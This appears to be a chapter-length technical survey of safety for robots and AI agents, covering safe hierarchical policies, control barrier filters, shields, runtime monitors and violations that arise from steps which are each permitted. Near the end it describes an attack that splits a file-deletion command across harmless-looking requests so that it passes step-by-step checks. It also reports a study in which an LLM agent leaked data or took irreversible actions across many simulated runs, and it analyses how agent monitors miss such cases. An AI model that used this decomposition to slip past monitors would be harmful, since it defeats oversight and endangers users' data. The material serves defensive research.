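Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes and on a simulated arm that pushes an object. An episode incurs one point of cost for every step in which the robot is too close to a wall, or the object is in a hazardous area. Each task has a limit on the average cost per episode. The table compares ITES with the most successful agent that had a single-level policy:

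| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best single-level success | That agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Some single-level agents had lower costs than ITES in the C-shaped maze, but mainly because they stood still. An agent can also stay within the cost limit and still violate the safety constraints. Episodes in the mazes last at most 500 steps, so a cost of 183 in the W-shaped maze means the robot spent more than a third of a full-length episode too close to a wall. In the C-shaped maze, the cost averaged 15.2 with a spread of 17.3, so some runs may have exceeded the limit.

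As on the large LogiCity map, much of the success in the C-shaped maze came from the hierarchy itself. Two other agents with subgoals, one of which had no safety training, solved the maze about as often as ITES. The safety components reduced the safety cost by 42% in that comparison. Subgoals also compensated for the short range of the world model. On a simpler navigation task, an agent that imagined its next steps but had no subgoals was considerably less safe, because its predictions became unreliable beyond ten steps. In that task, ITES set subgoals ten steps ahead, where the model's predictions were still reliable.

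Gorbov and colleagues trained one version of ITES with safety only for subgoals and another with safety only for actions. Adding safety at the subgoal level reduced the cost substantially. Adding it at the action level reduced the cost further and made it more consistent. When only the subgoals were safe, the cost varied widely because a subgoal sets only where the robot should be after 20 steps, and the robot could break the constraint on the way there. One trained robot may swing wide of the walls while another cuts the corner. The comparison covers one maze and five training runs per version, so it supports this explanation but gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

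The way the robot moves along the path can also be unsafe. Gorbov and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that accelerates too hard towards a safe subgoal. In the kitchen, half a metre from a person may be a safe place for the robot's hand to stop, but the hand can still break the speed rule just before it gets there.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) found a similar dependence on the lower level in simulated vehicles. A high-level policy selected driving skills, and the low-level policy within each skill had to respect the road boundaries. When the researchers randomly dropped these constraints half of the time, success rates fell in every environment, and performance fell most where the vehicles crossed paths.

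### Subgoals the robot cannot reach

A subgoal can be safe and still lead the robot into danger on the way there. When Gorbov and colleagues relied on the cost model alone, the high-level policy sometimes learned to place subgoals behind an obstacle. The low-level policy earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to the subgoal, so it is poorly prepared to take a detour. In a maze where being near walls is unsafe, heading straight for such a subgoal takes the robot into the unsafe area.

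One remedy is to propose only nearby subgoals. ITES builds on *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020), which restricts subgoals to states the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment this restriction does not exclude the best hierarchical policy. In practice, a neural network has to learn which states are close enough, and it can be wrong. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total cost the agent will incur between choosing a subgoal and the end of the episode. A subgoal behind a wall then gets a high cost estimate even if the subgoal itself is safe.

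### Commitment while the world changes

Under call-and-return, the agent cannot switch to another option until the current one stops. An approved skill, like an approved plan, can therefore become dangerous if the agent's surroundings change.

The natural solution is to let the agent interrupt a skill. Klissarov and colleagues describe a rule under which the agent drops a skill as soon as it expects more reward from choosing again. This never lowers the expected reward when the skills are fixed, but an agent that is still learning its skills may learn to stop each one after a single step, which removes the skill level. A similar rule could use safety in place of reward. POS applies its safety estimate only when the agent chooses a skill, but the estimate exists for every state along the way, so a sudden drop could trigger an interruption.

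Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) built an interruption of this kind into a simulated car in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*. The car first checks the risk of a manoeuvre such as a lane change, then reassesses it at every control step. If a manoeuvre passes the first check but its risk later crosses a threshold, the car ends it early and chooses again.

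More frequent decisions don't always make a robot more responsive. Many current robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of motor commands. The robot carries out part of the sequence before the network processes a new image, so it faces the commitment problem on a small scale. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* with a robot arm that picked cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of the model did best when it replanned after every 5 actions, and a version with more training did best with 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each sequence, so frequent replanning made it keep repeating the slow start. Models that replanned every 10 actions succeeded in 20% of trials when the arm stopped to wait for each new sequence, compared with 60–75% for methods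 that computed the next sequence while the arm was moving.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that long uninterrupted sequences of actions mainly help models that receive little of the robot's recent history. With enough history, the models that updated their actions most often performed best. Both studies measured task success, not safety, but a robot that cannot adjust to a moving cube is also unlikely to adjust to a moving person.

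Some skills are dangerous to interrupt. For example, a robot that is pouring boiling water should tilt the kettle back before it does anything else. *SkillHarness* (2026), a system that coordinates a robot's movement skills, lets the robot switch skills only during certain phases of the current one. In the other phases, higher-level reasoning can continue, but the robot keeps executing the current skill. Designers therefore have to make each skill able to handle new hazards that arise when the robot cannot switch.

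### Hand-overs between skills

Two skills that work separately can fail in sequence. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) explains that the second skill fails if the first ends in a state outside the second's initiation set. For example, a robot may put down a cup safely but leave the handle against the wall, where the next skill cannot grasp it.

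A skill that ends safely in a place with no safe way out can still have a safety score of 1, because the product in the POS equation includes no steps after the skill stops. The total cost estimate in ITES is better suited to this problem because it extends to the end of the episode.

Switching controllers between skills can itself cause problems. In *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a humanoid robot rearranged boxes using a sequence of skills, and most failures in long tasks occurred at the transition into placing a box. When each skill had its own version of the low-level controller, the motor commands jumped at the switch, which could disturb the box just before the robot tried to place it. A single controller shared by all the skills produced much smaller jumps.

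A planner that predicts the outcome of a sequence of skills also needs a description of the state between one skill and the next. Klissarov and colleagues compare three: the full range of possible end states, their average, and an abstract category such as "cup on table". The average is easy to compute but can be misleading. If a skill leaves the cup at the left edge of the table half of the time and at the right edge otherwise, the average position is safely in the middle, even though the cup is always at an edge. The abstract category makes long plans easier to search but omits how close the cup is to the edge.

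Designers can prevent many bad hand-overs by training each skill on the states that the previous one produces. The method in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) can run a trained skill many times in simulation, save the state at the end of each success, and start training the next skill from those states. For switches between backup controllers, *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) proposes checking that the new controller's safety constraints hold before it takes over. In practice, the two controllers must be able to reach some of the same states.

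*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) formally specifies each skill by a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a minimum probability of success from every entry state. Two skills can run in sequence if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second. If three skills linked this way each succeed with probability at least 0.95, the sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 0.86.

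The entry and exit states must include every fact that safety depends on. Suppose "make tea" ends with the cup in the robot's hand, and "carry the tea to the next room" can start whenever the robot holds a cup. The second skill can follow the first, but the robot may leave the kitchen with the hob on. Adding "hob off" to the entry condition of every skill that takes the robot out of the kitchen prevents this.

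## What can a filter on motor commands guarantee, and where does it fail?

A safety filter sits between a robot's controller and its motors and replaces any command that would leave the robot unable to avoid violating a safety constraint. If the filter's model of the robot is accurate, the filter can rule out violations whatever the planner proposes.

### Staying inside a safe set

The guarantee depends on forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a robot that starts inside it never leaves. Engineers describe the set with a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that the set is forward invariant exactly when h never decreases on the edge.

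Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which would stop a robot from ever moving closer to an obstacle. A control barrier function is less restrictive. It allows h to fall but limits how fast:

ḣ ≥ −κh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and κ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the set, h can fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, the robot has at least one available command that meets this condition.

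At each control step, the controller proposes a command uₚ, and the filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − uₚ‖² while keeping ḣ ≥ −κh. In the usual robot models, ḣ depends linearly on u, so this is a small quadratic program that a robot can solve in real time.

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v towards the top of a staircase, which is a distance d away, and can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a suitable function is:

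h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would remain after full braking. Ames and colleagues give a general method that produces it. The designer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the robot began the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, the backup manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition, so there is always at least one command the filter can permit.

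At d = 1 m and v = 1 m/s, h is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If the robot brakes at a rate b, then d shrinks at the rate v and v shrinks at the rate b, which gives:

ḣ = −v + vb/a = −1 + b/2

With κ = 1 per second, the condition becomes −1 + b/2 ≥ −0.75, so the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. If the controller proposes speeding up, the filter makes the robot brake at exactly 0.5 m/s². If the controller proposes braking at 1 m/s², the filter changes nothing. The requirement depends strongly on speed, as these values for d = 1 m show:

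| Speed (m/s) | h (m) | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | Acceleration of no more than 1.75 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | Braking of at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | Braking of at least 1.42 m/s² |
| 2.0 | 0 | Full braking, 2 m/s² |

### Why distance alone is not enough

A simpler filter might use h = d. Then ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain b because braking takes time to change the speed. Whether the barrier condition holds at a given instant therefore doesn't depend on b, so the optimisation can't use it to choose b. Braking at a fixed distance doesn't solve this, because a fast robot needs more room to slow down, as the hand approaching a person did.

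Ames and colleagues describe another solution, which adds a condition on the second derivative of h. For h = d, with both of its constants set to 1 per second, this condition is b ≥ 2v − d. It is easy to derive but doesn't account for the strength of the brakes. At 3 m from the stairs and 3 m/s, the robot could still stop within 2.25 m, but the condition requires braking at 3 m/s². The brakes can't deliver that, so the filter would have no command to permit.

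A filter can work from distance alone when the command is a velocity. The robot arm filter by Brunke and colleagues, which kept a cup of water away from a laptop, uses only positions because it outputs joint velocities and relies on a lower-level controller to reach them.

Barrier functions can also enforce some rules about a later moment by turning them into constraints that apply at every instant leading up to it. In simulations that Ames and colleagues describe, a two-legged robot had to land each foot on a stepping stone. The filter kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, with the circles placed so that the gap between them led to the stone.

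### Shields that look ahead

For an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions, engineers can compute a shield in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compile a safety rule written in temporal logic into an automaton, like the one for the hob rule. They combine the automaton with a simplified model of the environment and treat the result as a game in which the environment and the agent take turns. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches an unsafe state. Software finds all the states from which the agent can always avoid losing, and the shield removes any action that could take the agent out of them.

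Suppose a robot approaches the stairs on a grid. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. With one free cell ahead and a speed of 3, the robot falls even if it brakes, because it still moves two cells. The software marks this state as lost, along with every other state where all actions cause an immediate fall. It then marks the states where every action leads to a fall or a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.

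Suppose the robot is moving at a speed of 2 with four free cells ahead, and proposes to speed up to 3. It would move three cells and not fall. The shield still removes this action, because the robot would then have one free cell ahead and a speed of 3, and could no longer avoid a fall. Although the shield checks one action at a time, each check covers everything that could follow from that action.

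When outcomes are random, a shield can use probabilities instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action a in state s as:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest violation probability the agent could achieve from there. The shield removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If no action passes, it permits only the least risky ones. In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few violations during training. An agent without a shield also learned to collect a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava.

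Even with this look-ahead, small risks can build up over a task, as they can within a skill, because each calculation assumes the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a budget for the entire run. The budget starts as the total probability of violation the designer will accept, and the shield permits only choices after which the expected remaining budget is no larger than the current one.

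### What the model has to get right

A shield's guarantee holds in the real world only if its model is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do that matters to the rule. The model can leave out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the floor, and it can include events that never happen, which only makes the shield more cautious. But if it omits that a wet floor lengthens the braking distance, the shield may approve an action that sends the robot down the stairs.

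The shield also needs a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds, where no translation is necessary. In other environments, the user has to write both the model and the translation function. The paper's software stores each state of the model individually, so it works only for small state spaces.

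Designers often have to estimate the probabilities in the model from data. If a robot has crossed a tile 100 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the chance of slipping is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate an interval for every transition and build a shield that is safe for the worst values within the intervals.

They tested this method on two versions of each of three simulated environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, shields that used the simplest estimates often failed to reach the required probability of safety. The robust shields reached it, although each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. Their main drawback was that they were too cautious when data were scarce. In one environment, the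 smallest samples produced intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

More data can't prove that an event is impossible, so designers have to specify which transitions can occur or assume that any possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

### Turning meaning into limits on movement

An ordinary filter receives positions and speeds but not the purpose of a movement. A robot's hand comes close to a person both when it offers a cup and when it is about to hit them. A filter that enforces a minimum distance blocks both movements, and one without such a rule may allow both.

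Brunke and colleagues' forbidden regions give the filter some of the missing information. Their system also adjusts how quickly h may fall. The limit is normally h², but it drops to h²/4 when an LLM judges that the robot should be careful, so a cup of water can approach the edge of a forbidden region at no more than a quarter of the usual maximum rate.

For the rule "do not tilt the cup", the system adds a penalty to the optimisation that grows as the hand turns further from its orientation at pick-up and as it turns faster. On the real arm, the median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

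A penalty is weaker than a constraint because the filter can still tilt the cup if other terms in the optimisation outweigh the penalty. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty because a strict limit could have left the optimisation without a solution. Over 40 human-steered movements, the filter had no violations involving forbidden regions, collisions or joint limits, but this result doesn't cover tilting. The hardware results therefore support a guarantee about where the cup goes, but only a tendency to keep it upright.

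The filter did not slow people down. In a user study where participants steered the arm to move a bottle, they completed 132 transfers an hour with the filter and 120 without it. The share of time in violation was zero with the filter and 5% without it.

A filter on motor commands works only for rules that designers can express as limits on position, speed or orientation. Rules about the order of steps still need a check on the plan.

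### Errors in the model and the sensors

A filter can calculate correctly and still let the robot fall down the stairs if it overestimates the robot's braking. Suppose a heavy load reduces the real braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², but the filter still assumes 2. At 1 m from the stairs and 2 m/s, the filter calculates that the robot needs exactly 1 m to stop, so h is zero and it commands full braking. The robot actually needs 1.33 m, so it overshoots the edge by 0.33 m.

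Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the safe set, the barrier condition makes h rise again, which brings the robot back. This works only if the robot has a strong enough command available. In the braking example, a negative h calls for more than full braking, so the robot stops too late.

A safety margin is more dependable. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays forward invariant despite disturbances. Designers can therefore start with a set small enough that the larger one is still safe. For the loaded robot, they could put a = 1.5 m/s² into the formula for h, and the filter would command full braking at 1.33 m instead of 1 m. The robot would be slower near stairs when it carried nothing, but it would stop in time with the load.

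Margins cover only errors whose size the designers can bound. If the cameras miss a laptop entirely, the filter has no forbidden region to enforce around it, and a wider margin around the other objects may not help.

### When no command satisfies every rule

Two constraints can be impossible to satisfy together even when each is easy to satisfy alone. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) simulated a drone that was flying away from two radio stations and had to stay within 500 m of both. The drone could meet either limit alone by braking and steering towards that station. But steering towards one station meant steering away from the other, so only straight braking helped with both. At 20 m/s, even the strongest braking available would soon be too weak to keep the drone within both limits.

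A plain filter detects this conflict only when it has no permitted command left. Yang and He instead calculate a margin, the largest amount by which a single command can satisfy all the constraints at once. The margin is negative exactly when no command satisfies them all. At each step, their controller considers nine commands, ranging from the plain filter's choice to the one with the largest current margin. It predicts the margin half a second ahead for each and picks the smallest change that keeps the margin above a chosen level.

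In a larger simulation, four drones had to stay in radio contact while one of them flew to a ship. Yang and He ran it from 20 slightly different starting positions. In every run, the plain filter ran out of permitted commands after about 32 seconds. The new controller intervened one or two seconds before that point and completed the task in all 20 runs. When the ship was 10% closer, the new controller never intervened, and both controllers succeeded. Early intervention worked here, but predicting one step ahead can't guarantee that a permitted command will always exist.

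Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that a filter can always satisfy certain combinations of upper and lower limits, but the proof assumes that commands can be any size. Real motors have limits, and *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that a constraint on the robot's state and a constraint on its commands can each be feasible alone but not together.

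If designers can't rule out a conflict, they can decide in advance which constraint should give way, as Brunke and colleagues did with tilting. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) lets robots breach the barrier condition by a limited amount and enlarges the safety margin to compensate, so the robots still stay within the original safe set. Raising the penalty for a breach makes it smaller, but no penalty can remove the part caused by the robots' limited braking.

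### Robots that freeze

A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a laptop lies between a cup and its destination. The controller commands the arm to move the cup straight ahead, and the filter removes the forward part of the command. Since the command had no sideways part, the arm stops at the edge of the forbidden region. It stays there as long as the higher-level plan keeps producing the same command.

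Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a widely used controller can leave a robot stuck at an obstacle. The controller combines a barrier function with a second function that draws the robot towards its goal. In their example, the goal is behind a round obstacle, and the second function penalizes sideways displacement six times as heavily as displacement along the line to the goal. When the robot starts to go round the obstacle, the controller pulls it back to the centre line, and it settles at the obstacle's edge. This happened even to a robot that started well off to one side. If the two penalties were equal, the robot could still stop at the same point, but the slightest disturbance would send it round.

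Reis and colleagues rotate the second function as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never lines up exactly with the direction of the obstacle. They proved that this removes all the stuck points on the obstacle's edge for a certain class of robots and obstacles. Another remedy, proposed in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), is to train the controller together with its filter. Some simulated robots got stuck at an obstacle before this training, but all of them reached the goal afterwards. One stuck point apparently remained, but it was unstable, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with this kind of filter.

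Groups of robots can deadlock, meaning they freeze because each blocks the others. Rostomyan and colleagues let designers set how much each robot yields to each of the others, and derive conditions on these settings that prevent deadlock. In simulation, their method also worked when some robots failed.

A better plan can also prevent freezing. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed safety controller beneath a learned planner in simulated groups of vehicles and drones. The planner gives each agent a new target position every eight time steps. A simple controller proposes a movement towards the target, and the safety controller adjusts the movement.

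The safety controller adds a variable to each constraint, equal to the agent's current safety margin. States and their matching margins form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the controller permits only movements along it. As the agent nears a violation, the rate at which the margin can shrink falls to zero, much as with a barrier function. The required distance between agents includes a braking term, v²/(2a). Using a direct formula instead of solving a quadratic program at each step cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to about 9.

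Guo and colleagues tested the simple controller alone, then added the safety controller, and finally added the learned planner. The table gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout, and the percentage that also reached their goals, in four of the six environments:

| Environment | Simple controller: safe | With safety controller: safe | With safety controller: reached goal | With planner too: safe | With planner too: reached goal |
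|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles sharing a set of goals | 32.2 | 97.6 | 49.2 | 99.8 | 87.3 |
| Vehicles with one goal each | 62.4 | 98.8 | 71.0 | 99.7 | 71.9 |
| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61.0 | 97.2 | 54.7 | 98.6 | 64.7 |
| Drones with simple dynamics | 74.4 | 99.6 | 42.9 | 99.8 | 93.7 |

The safety controller provided most of the safety on its own, but it left many agents stuck or on poor routes. Adding the planner more than doubled the drones' success rate, because it could choose targets that the agents could reach without blocking one another. The planner made almost no difference for vehicles with one goal each.

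The safe rates are below 100% even though Guo and colleagues proved that the controller prevents all collisions. They attribute the remaining violations to differences between the proof and the simulation. The proof treats time as continuous, but the simulation advances in steps. Each agent also accounts only for its three nearest neighbours and estimates their motion from local observations. An agent moving in two dimensions can satisfy at most two active constraints exactly, so a third can cause a small error. Guo and colleagues also say that the controller is less suitable for tasks with complex physical contact, such as handling and carrying objects, which make up most of a kitchen robot's work.

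## How can steps that are each permitted add up to a violation?

An office assistant is allowed to send mail and to read customers' files, which it needs to answer complaints. If it reads a file and then sends mail, the customer's record can leave the company even though each step passed its own check. A breach like this, caused by a combination of steps that are each allowed, is a violation by interaction. It differs from the build-up of risk within a skill, where every step carries a small chance of harm on its own.

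### Six kinds of interaction

| Interaction | Example | Why each step passes |
|---|---|---|
| One step undoes a condition that another relies on | The robot switches off the hob so that it can leave the kitchen, switches it on again to warm soup, then leaves | The planner approved leaving on the basis that the hob was off |
| Amounts accumulate | Three errands each use 30% of a battery that must keep 20% | One errand on a full battery leaves 70% |
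| Information flows from one step to a later one | The assistant reads a customer's file, then mails a summary to a supplier | The assistant may read files and send mail |
| A required follow-up never happens | The robot boils water and never switches off the hob | Every step it takes is allowed |
| Two agents interleave | One assistant confirms that a mailing list contains only staff, a second adds a supplier, and the first sends a customer's record to the list | The first assistant's check was correct when it ran |
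| A step leads to a state with no safe continuation | The robot reaches the far end of the building with 21% charge, and driving to the charger takes 5% | The battery is still above its limit |

Planning researchers studied the first kind of interaction in the 1970s. In one puzzle, block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table, and the two goals are to put A on B and B on C. A planner that starts by getting A onto B must take A off again before it can move B. A planner that starts by putting B on C must take B off again before it can move C and free A. Pursuing the goals one at a time therefore fails in either order, but a planner can reach both by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman.

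Later planners recorded which step supplies each condition and which step relies on it. Any other step that could remove the condition between those two is a threat. In the kitchen, "switch off the hob" supplies a condition that "leave the kitchen" relies on, and "warm the soup" threatens that condition. The planner can remove the threat by placing "warm the soup" before "switch off the hob" or after the robot returns.

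Protective measures can also undo each other. Thomas (2016) gives an example from the battery fires on the Boeing 787. The software met all its requirements, but when battery voltage was low, the power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not be directed out of the cabin.

When two agents' actions interleave, the problem arises between the check and the action. The first assistant could prevent it by locking the mailing list until the message has gone. In the last example in the table, no later check can help, because the robot will break the battery limit whether it drives to the charger or stands still, which also uses power. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues compute avoid such states by removing the actions that lead to them.

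Attackers can create these interactions deliberately. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for one function that returns a deletion command and another that returns the top-level directory, then tells the agent to run the two together.

### Why a check needs memory

A memoryless check evaluates only the proposed step. Suppose the assistant proposes to send a file called notes.txt to a supplier. In one run, the file contains meeting minutes. In another, the assistant has just copied a customer's record into it. The tool call is identical in both runs, so the check has to return the same result. Allowing the call leaks the record in the second run, and blocking it stops legitimate mail in the first, so the check cannot be both sound and transparent.

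A more intelligent checker would have the same problem, because the call doesn't contain the information that separates the two runs. A checker that opened the attachment would catch an exact copy of the record, but it could miss a paraphrase.

The two-state machine from Schneider solves the problem by remembering one fact:

| Current state | Assistant reads a customer file | Assistant sends outside mail | Any other step |
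|---|---|---|---|
| No record read | Allow, and move to "record read" | Allow | Allow |
| Record read | Allow | Block | Allow |

The machine allows the mail in the first run and blocks it in the second. A monitor with more memory could track which files received text from a record, and so block harmless mail less often.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks rules by the information a monitor must keep to enforce them. Memoryless monitors are the weakest, and monitors with the full ordered history are the strongest. Between them are monitors that remember which events have occurred, but not their order or number. That record is enough for the machine above and for some established security rules, such as the Chinese Wall policy, which bars a consultant who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's.

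Fong also proved that these monitors cannot enforce every rule that monitors with a full history can. Suppose a rule allows the events a, b, c and d only in the order abcd or badc. After a and b, the monitor's memory is the same whichever came first. To permit both valid orders, it must then allow either c or d, so it also allows abdc, which breaks the rule.

The battery rule has a similar problem. A monitor that records only whether the robot has run an errand can't distinguish one errand from two, so it needs a running total. Let u be the percentage of charge used since the battery was last full, and c the percentage the next errand needs. The monitor allows the errand if u + c ≤ 80, and then adds c to u. The first two errands bring the total to 30 and then 60, but the third would bring it to 90, so the monitor blocks it. In whole percentages, u has only 81 possible values, so the monitor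 is still a finite automaton. Spacecraft operators set similar rules, such as a limit on the total time an instrument may be on.

Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider observes that the rules used in real systems seem to need only modest amounts.

The robot doesn't need a running total if it can read its battery gauge, because the remaining charge already reflects what earlier errands used. The gauge would read 70%, then 40%, and a check before the third errand would predict 10% and block the errand. The violation goes undetected when someone approves the three errands separately, assuming a full battery each time. No sensor shows whether the assistant has read a customer's file, so a check on outgoing mail still needs a log.

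### What a monitor can enforce by halting or editing

Memory doesn't make every rule enforceable. Schneider's result that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties follows from three facts about such monitors:

- They judge each run by its own steps, so they cannot enforce a rule that depends on what the agent would have done in other runs.
- They cannot rely on future steps. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it even if a later step could put things right, because the agent might never take that step.
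- They can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

A monitor that works by halting the agent can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and no later step can repair it.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a shop. After a customer pays, the monitor blocks everything the seller tries to do except provide the service. The seller can't move on to other business, but can still do nothing and never provide the service the customer paid for.

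A halting monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, such as the deadlines discussed earlier, but it can enforce other timed rules. In an example from Basin and colleagues, logins are banned for three time units after a failure, and a monitor enforces the ban by refusing each login during that period.

Schneider notes that halting also works for a deadline measured in the agent's steps instead of seconds. If the kitchen robot must switch off the hob within ten of its own steps, a monitor can halt it after nine. The robot never takes a tenth step, so it never breaks the rule, but the hob stays on and is still dangerous.

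Designers can write a separate halting monitor for each rule and safely use the monitors together. Each monitor only removes possible runs, and removing runs never breaks a safety property, so the combination enforces all the rules. However, the monitors may together leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to do.

Monitors that can edit an agent's actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt the agent. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that hold back a program's actions while the program carries on as if they had taken effect. The monitor releases all the held actions when they satisfy the rule.

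One of their examples is a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, because a program can always comply later by performing the audit. The monitor holds every action until the audit arrives. If it never arrives, none of the program's actions takes effect, and a run with no actions complies with the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for rules they call renewal properties, provided that a program can decide whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing is allowed. Under a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. A compliant run therefore keeps reaching points where the run so far complies, and the monitor can release the held actions at those points. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

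A monitor that holds back actions until no file is open cannot enforce a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed. Suppose a program always opens its next file before it closes the last one. It eventually closes every file, but after the first step there is always a file open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions.

The method also works only if the monitor can delay actions without the agent noticing. The office monitor could hold replies to complaints until the assistant records them in the complaints log. But Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program then waits for an answer. The problem is worse for a robot, because water doesn't boil while the monitor holds back the command to light the hob.

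### Predicting a violation

A monitor that remembers earlier steps can block the last step before a breach. Two systems for LLM agents also estimate the chance of a breach several steps ahead, when the agent may still have better alternatives.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) defines safety drift as a sequence of actions that each appear safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety property. Its monitor tracks three things during a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can never fall. Twelve rules assign each combination one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run counts as violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

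The monitor treats movement between these levels as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the chances by counting transitions in recorded runs. From "mild", an agent stayed at "mild" with probability 0.74, moved to "elevated" with probability 0.13, and went straight to "violated" with probability 0.13. From "elevated", the chance of a violation on the next step was 0.07. The chance of a violation within two steps of "mild" is therefore:

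0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps, it rises to 46%.

The data came from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, on 40 simulated tasks. The agent committed a violation in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with three others on 72 runs that they had kept out of the training data:

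| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| LLM judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| LLM judge, with the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift gave warnings an average of 3.7 steps in advance. The results for the LLM judge suggest that a monitor needs a good way to use recent history, not just access to it.

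The comparison favours SafetyDrift, however. The labels that define a violation come from the same rules that set the monitor's risk levels. These rules depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used and ignore the content of messages. If the agent removed all personal details before sending a summary, the run could still count as a violation, and an LLM judge that correctly approved the message would be marked wrong.

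The type of task also predicts most of the outcomes. Across all 357 runs, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). This is about as good as SafetyDrift's result on the test runs, so the detection figures provide little evidence that tracking the agent's steps helps. Tracking could still help to decide when to intervene.

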